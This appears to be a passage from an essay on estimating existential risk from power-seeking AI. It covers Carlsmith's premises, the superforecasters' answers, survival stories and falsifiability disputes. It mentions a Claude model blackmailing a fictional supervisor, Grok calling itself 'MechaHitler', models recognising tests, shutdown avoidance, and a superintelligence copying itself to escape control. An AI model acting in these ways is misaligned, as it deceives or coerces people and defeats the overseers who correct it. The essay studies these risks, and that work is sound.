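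Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070, partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He then gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, which is why one can multiply them. The table shows how many of 1,000 imagined futures are left after each step. The last column gives the answers of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, whom the company Good Judgment asked about the same premises. They come from Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

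| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Futures left out of 1,000 | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 650 | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 208 | 58% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 | 25% |
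| 5. This grows until they permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 54 | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 | 40% |

Carlsmith multiplies 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 to get 0.051, a rough estimate of about 5%. Using the lowest and highest numbers he found reasonable, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

He hesitated most over the third premise. Engineers select systems that do well on something they can measure, without directly controlling their goals, so he expects a completely trustworthy system to be very hard to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that.

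On the fourth premise, he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings but doubts that everyone will heed them. On the fifth, he notes that losing control of the future would be much worse than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

The sixth premise would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future. This might happen if very intelligent systems tended to end up with similar, benign goals. Carlsmith doubts they would, but notes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule it out.

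In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He must have become more worried about a later step, or about catastrophes that the six premises leave out, because greater confidence that such systems are coming can't explain the whole increase. Even if the first two premises were certain and the others unchanged, the product would be 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, just under 10%.

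### Granting the first two premises

Much of the doubt about Carlsmith's first two premises has gone since 2021. AI systems now solve famous mathematical problems and carry out research tasks that would take a person hours, and Claude 4 needed some understanding of power to blackmail a fictional supervisor. The incentives are also clear, since companies pay for these agents and use them to build the next ones. One could still object that proving theorems brings little power, but this leaves much less doubt than Carlsmith started with.

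If we grant both premises, his 2021 figures give about 10%, nearly double the original. His estimate in 2026 should be somewhat different, because when the systems arrived also matters. He put the third premise at 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to work on the problem. If the systems are already here, engineers had about five years to prepare, and more than forty years remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong. On the other hand, the evidence that safety training can carry over to new areas is a reason to lower the 40%.

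The remaining doubt is about the four premises that are hardest to test. Laboratories can partly test the third by measuring how much extra effort it takes to build a system that never seeks power, but this gets harder as models learn to recognise tests. A trillion dollars of damage would be easy to notice, but only after the harm was done. The sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, so no observation will settle it.

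The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because only the disempowerment itself would directly confirm it. Before then, people can look at how well societies recover from smaller failures. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements, citing nuclear accidents, which contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. The fifth premise would become less likely if AI incidents led to lasting fixes, and more likely if the same kind of failure kept recurring on a larger scale.

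The superforecasters' answers show that the estimate of risk depends heavily on these later steps. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, they multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build these systems and find them hard to make safe, and much more confident that people would cope. If the first two premises are granted, the remaining four multiply to about 0.3% for the superforecasters and 10% for Carlsmith.

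Carlsmith did not move far towards the forecasters. He found their written arguments unpersuasive, and their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. He also sees little reason to defer to them on the sixth premise, since it is mostly a matter of philosophy. But replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% raises their overall estimate only to 0.7%. The largest disagreement is over the fifth premise, where he said 40% and they said 5%.

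### Four ways to survive

An argument with several premises fails if any one of them is false, so we can also start from good outcomes and ask which premise each would make false. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this for an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four main "survival stories", two for each premise. The last column of this table adds the step in Carlsmith's argument that each story would make false.

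| Story | What happens | Premise it falsifies | Step it breaks in Carlsmith's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | 1 |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | 2, if the penalties outweigh the rewards |
| Alignment | AI's goals don't lead it to destroy us | If powerful, it destroys us | 3 or 4 |
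| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | If powerful, it destroys us | 4 or 5 |

Some of these have two possible entries because we can't tell from survival alone which premise was false. If safe systems are easy to build, Carlsmith's third premise is false. If they are hard to build but engineers manage it, the third premise is true and the fourth is false. In the second case, someone who predicted that alignment would be very difficult could have been right, even though nothing terrible happened.

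Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for every story. So much money and talent is going into AI that a technical plateau is less likely, and even after a plateau, millions of systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy. The progress of 2026 weakens the plateau story but doesn't refute it, because progress could still stall before AI is able to destroy humanity.

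A ban would have to last a very long time, even though each company and country would gain by breaking it. An accident might frighten people into a ban, but air pollution kills around seven million people a year and governments haven't systematically banned the machines that cause it.

Alignment only requires an AI with no reason to destroy us, such as one interested solely in obscure mathematics. But even that AI might compete with us for resources. If it ignored us completely, companies would go on to build a more useful one.

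Oversight has to work almost perfectly, because the paper considers survival over a few thousand years. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, the chance of surviving three thousand years would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. Over fifty years it would be about 95%. The case against oversight is therefore much weaker for Carlsmith's question about 2070.

The paper calculates the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 10% chance of success gets a 66% chance of destruction (0.9<sup>4</sup>). Someone who gives each a 90% chance gets one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues think the second person is unreasonably confident. They note that if there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI emerges, keeping the overall risk below 5% requires more than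 75% confidence in alignment or oversight.

That is a fair challenge to optimists, but the method shares a weakness with Carlsmith's. Someone with no idea about any of the steps might assign 50% to each. The four survival stories would then give a 6.25% chance of destruction, Carlsmith's six premises would give 1.6%, and his shorter version with three premises would give 12.5%. These estimates differ only because the number of steps differs, since the person knows no more in one case than in another.

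Carlsmith saw this problem and wrote the shorter version partly to check for it. His own answers there were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%, though he admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the six. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suspects that the framing produces estimates that are too low. Lifland would ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it avoids one particular catastrophe. Others prefer to list many routes to disaster, which tends to raise the estimate.

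Carlsmith also calls his figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

### What a bare possibility can do

The claim that a smart machine would have to be kind is universal, so a single possible exception refutes it. Carlsmith, following Russell, gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it smarter will make it better at losing, and won't make it try to win. But the possibility of an unkind superintelligence doesn't refute the weaker claim that a superintelligence would *probably* be kind, which depends on what training tends to produce.

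A possibility can also justify precaution when the stakes are high enough. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument fails, but they still conclude that the risk is worth investigating because so much would be lost if they were wrong. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and most governments would spend a lot to prevent 800 deaths.

That calculation needs the one-in-ten-million figure, though, and showing that an outcome is possible doesn't tell us how probable it is. The chance could be one in ten, or it could be as small as the chance of a hundred coin tosses all landing heads, which would make the expected number of deaths practically zero. A superintelligence could kill everyone, but it could also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise have done so. If a mere possibility of extinction were enough to justify any precaution, it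 would justify both stopping work on superintelligence and hurrying to build it.

Investigation is the exception, because it takes few resources and makes sense whichever way the answer turns out. Halting AI development for decades would have much larger downsides, including delays to any cures and discoveries it would have led to, so anyone who proposes it needs an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

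## Is it a fault if nothing could refute a claim yet?

An estimate of risk is useful only if evidence can change it. Some critics say no evidence could count against warnings about superintelligence, because the people who give them can interpret any event as consistent with them.

A reader of *Superintelligence* complained on LessWrong that the book has no clear line of argument, only a list of possibilities that all end in a similar disaster. If someone rules out one road to superintelligence or extinction, the reader argued, another takes its place, so no amount of contrary evidence would ever be enough. One of the reader's examples was Bostrom's suggestion that an attempt to emulate the human brain might instead lead to a machine that mixes some of the brain's principles with artificial methods, and it is hard to say what would disprove that.

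Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a different charge against a later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if companies keep training AI systems by anything like current methods, the systems will develop preferences very unlike ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accept that nobody could reasonably demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they ask for predictions about the systems that come before it. If the theory has none, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable", and its method is closer to theology than to science.

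### How much of this applies to the four books?

Barnett and colleagues criticize a claim made with near certainty, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Ord's estimate is one in ten, and Bostrom's readers disagree about whether he thinks catastrophe is likely or only plausible. Being almost sure of something untested is much odder than giving it a one-in-ten chance.

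The four books also make claims that apply to systems that come before superintelligence, such as the instrumental convergence thesis, which the shutdown experiments partly test. The charge that a claim can't yet be refuted fits the treacherous turn better, because Bostrom expects a machine with bad goals to behave well while it is weak.

Barnett and colleagues undercut their own charge of untestability when they argue that the evidence counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including Claude's blackmail and an episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human faults, and that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. If these observations favour human-like drives over alien ones, then the theory of alien drives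 is testable and the evidence so far counts against it.

The remaining complaint is about how the claim's defenders behave. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that capable language models would be easy to make friendly, then said their theory had always allowed for it. Popper also objected to defending theories in this way.

S.K., who annotated the essay line by line on LessWrong, replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by destroying us. This explains why a clever model with bad goals wouldn't try, but not why clumsier ones wouldn't try and fail. If nearly all training produced dangerous goals, we should expect to catch a fair number of inept plots, so their rarity is some evidence against that view.

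Barnett and colleagues also compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. We judge it implausible because colleagues have shared an enormous number of cookies, and almost none were poisoned. We have no such record for machines that could gain by killing us. The example shows that suspicion shouldn't grow without evidence, but not how suspicious to be at the start.

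### Many routes to one disaster

A finite list of routes can be checked one at a time. Bostrom describes five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological improvement of human brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He says that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will work.

If each of the five routes independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. Ruling out one route lowers this to 59%, ruling out a second lowers it to 49%, and ruling out all five lowers it to zero. So evidence against individual routes does accumulate, though ruling out the first few makes only a modest difference.

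The routes also share some assumptions. All five require that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible, so a proof that it isn't would rule out all of them. This shared requirement means that 67% may be too high. If there is a 50% chance that such intelligence is possible, and each route has a 40% chance of working if it is, then each route still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>), or about 46%.

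A long list of routes does not make up for each one being very unlikely. If a hundred independent routes each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one happens is about one in ten thousand.

The reader's charge would be fair against an author who thought of a new route every time a critic ruled out an old one. An author can guard against this by setting aside some probability in advance, say 5%, for routes that nobody has thought of. If critics then rule out every route on the list, the author is left with roughly that 5% and can't quietly raise it.

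Aircraft engineers face a similar list, since an aeroplane can crash for many reasons and fixing one fault leaves the rest, yet nobody calls their work untestable. But they have records of how often each fault has caused a crash, whereas the probabilities for Bostrom's routes are largely guesswork.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, answered the reader on LessWrong and recommended Carlsmith's report, whose chain of premises provides the single line of argument that the reader found missing. He agreed that *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if Bostrom had made several bold near-term predictions that came true, and said that in this weak sense almost every book is unfalsifiable. But he said that evidence could change the minds of people who accept its argument. The only bold near-term prediction he remembered was that there would not be another AI winter, and he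 didn't have the book to hand. The opening chapter makes no such forecast, and Bostrom's near-term forecasts, about Go and brain emulation, have little bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

### Theories that agree about the present

The LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggests that OpenAI publicly make a falsifiable claim about its ability to control its AI. A spectacular failure would alert the public, and success would be evidence that extreme precautions are unnecessary. The commenter 1a3orn replied that people worried about AI could do this without OpenAI, by making their own surprising predictions about something other than the end of the world.

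Kokotajlo answered that they already had. He said that about a decade earlier they had predicted that human-level AI would arrive within their lifetimes. They had also expected it to be an agent instead of a passive tool, and a single system that handled many tasks instead of a set of separate services. They had predicted that companies and nations would race to build it and sacrifice safety.

These predictions have held up well, but other commenters pointed out that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted much of this in the 1990s. The success of these predictions is evidence for the worried camp over people who thought human-level AI was a fantasy, but it is little evidence for that camp over optimists who expected the same machines and thought they would turn out well.

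Kokotajlo next argued that "Falsifiability is symmetric." He imagined people arguing about a dog in a burning room. If some predicted that the fire would grow and others that it would go out, watching the fire would show who was right. That would not settle a disagreement with someone who also expected the fire to grow but thought the dog would somehow survive. If two theories imply the same things about the present, neither has passed a test that the other failed, so it is unfair to call only one of them unfalsifiable.

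One reply is that theories compatible with every result are at a disadvantage. Suppose one theory implies a 90% chance that the next generation of models will be easier to correct than the last, while a vaguer theory implies a 50% chance. If the models are easier to correct, the odds of the first theory against the second rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If they aren't, those odds fall by a factor of 5, and this is the only case in which the vaguer theory gains.

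The two sides partly mean different things by "falsifiable". In Popper's sense, it describes a single statement, and a statement can be unfalsifiable even though its negation is falsifiable. No number of days without a return could refute "Jesus will come again", which has no date, but one appearance would refute "Jesus will never come again". Kokotajlo uses the word for a relation between two theories. If the return has some chance of happening each day under one theory and none under the other, each day without a return slightly favours the second, and evidence can move us in either direction.

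On the central question, Kokotajlo is mostly right. Neither "an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably be catastrophic" nor "it would probably be harmless" can be tested until such a system exists. But Barnett and colleagues hold a more specific view, which can be tested on the next few generations of models. They expect developers to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and fixing them, and they say that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became dramatically more controllable. If faults recurred in more serious forms despite the fixes, that would be evidence against their view and for a theory on which control gets harder.

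### What should happen before the end?

1a3orn argued that if someone predicted doom by asteroid, we would want to know where in the sky to look for it before moving everybody into underground bunkers. 1a3orn asked, "Why would their knowledge extend to one thing, but not the other?"

The usual answer is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Climate scientists can say something about the climate of 2100, though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. However, a forecast for 2100 comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would be suspect without them. Similarly, an astronomer tracking an asteroid could say where it will be next month, but might not know its colour. We can expect a forecaster to predict the stages that the theory itself implies, but not everything that happens before a disaster.

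Harder cases for 1a3orn also have such stages. A physicist can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but can be practically certain that it will decay within an hour. But the physicist can also predict that about 500 of a thousand such atoms will be left after one minute, and about 250 after two. Someone who expects the chess program Stockfish to beat an amateur can predict that the amateur's position will get worse, though not which moves Stockfish will make. In both cases the confidence also comes from a long record of decaying atoms or finished games.

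A claim that something is possible isn't at fault just because nothing could refute it yet. Leonardo da Vinci saw birds fly and concluded that people could too, and he didn't need to foresee the stages of aircraft design to be right. Similarly, someone can hold that a superintelligence could be dangerous without predicting anything about next year's models. But someone who gives a high probability of disaster should give some account of the stages before it.

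Bostrom and Russell are less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares, so they have less of an obligation to say what we should observe in advance. Their theories still imply some stages, such as bad objectives becoming harder to correct and progress accelerating as machines do more of the research. Neither author says when these stages will happen, but we could recognise them without knowing the dates in advance.

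Getting the early stages right might not settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

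The experts were less surprised about AI, but across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk. This is weak evidence about whether well-chosen questions would help, since many of the questions were about things like the price of hydrogen. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

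### How far should weak evidence move a belief?

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Over the project, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

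One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty. The institute notes that such a small effect isn't surprising when people disagree so much, because they would already disagree less if one question could settle the matter.

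The report describes how a fairly informative question would work for someone who begins with a 25% belief that a catastrophe is coming, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose this person thinks some good news has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of the news is then 20%.

| What happens | Likelihood ratio | Odds of catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe |
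|---|---|---|---|
| The good news arrives | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 to 3 | about 6% |
| It doesn't arrive | 0.95 / 0.75 ≈ 1.27 | 1.27 to 3 | about 30% |

Neither result refutes anything. The likelier one, no good news, should raise the person's belief in doom by only about five points, and treating it as proof would be as wrong as ignoring it. But if five independent questions like this all brought no good news, the belief would rise from 25% to about 52%. It would take about seven such results to cancel one piece of good news.

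Weighted by their chances, 6% and 30% average to the 25% the person started with, so they can't expect beforehand to end up more worried. Someone who says that recent events have increased their worry must therefore admit that other events would have reduced it, and should be able to name a few. Asking them to do so is a better test of whether their belief responds to evidence than asking what would refute it.

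Researchers can get better at finding good questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* drew on interviews with 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI and existential risk, and found initial evidence that structured interviews produce more informative questions than the usual methods.

### Warnings that cannot wait for the event

A claim that nobody can test may still be true. In 1900 nobody could check whether the far side of the Moon had craters, because it always faces away from the Earth. The claims that it had craters and that it had none were equally untestable, so being untestable couldn't count against either. In October 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side, and the pictures showed craters.

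The event that would test a warning may be the one people are trying to prevent. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly. They consider the reply that there will be checkpoints at which people can notice the danger and stop. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off.

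Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help after somebody had built a superintelligence, because it could anticipate attempts to stop it and copy itself elsewhere. They find an earlier checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before building it and agree not to build it. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

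Whether there will be useful tests beforehand depends partly on how gradually AI becomes powerful. Barnett and colleagues argue that there is a wide range of capability between a harmless machine and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, they note, would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. AI systems in that range would sometimes be able to resist control, and people could observe and correct this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection with a story about enslaved dragons, who will roast their masters once fully grown, however slowly they grow.

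Barnett and colleagues are right that a story about dragons is no evidence about AI, but the story does illustrate a real limit. Although gradual progress would provide many more tests, some close to the event, the final step would still be new.

Simplified models are a common substitute for the real event, but using them is difficult too. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would result in human extinction. This is a stronger claim than Russell's related warning about fixed objectives. They take no position on whether it is true, but identify conditions a model must meet to tell us anything about the arguments for it. They raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the dynamics behind such a risk, whether or not the risk is real.

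A simulated world with no people in it can't show that people are in danger or that they are safe, so the warning would rest on arguments whose premises have to be checked separately. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues defends such arguments, saying that it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future with "there's no empirical evidence". That is a fair point about the logic, but many of the premises, such as those about what training does to a system's goals, are empirical.

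A warning can become testable, as the one about asteroids did. After scientists realised that a large impact could cause mass extinction, governments paid astronomers to search the sky. Astronomers have now found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none of those is on course to hit us in the next hundred years.
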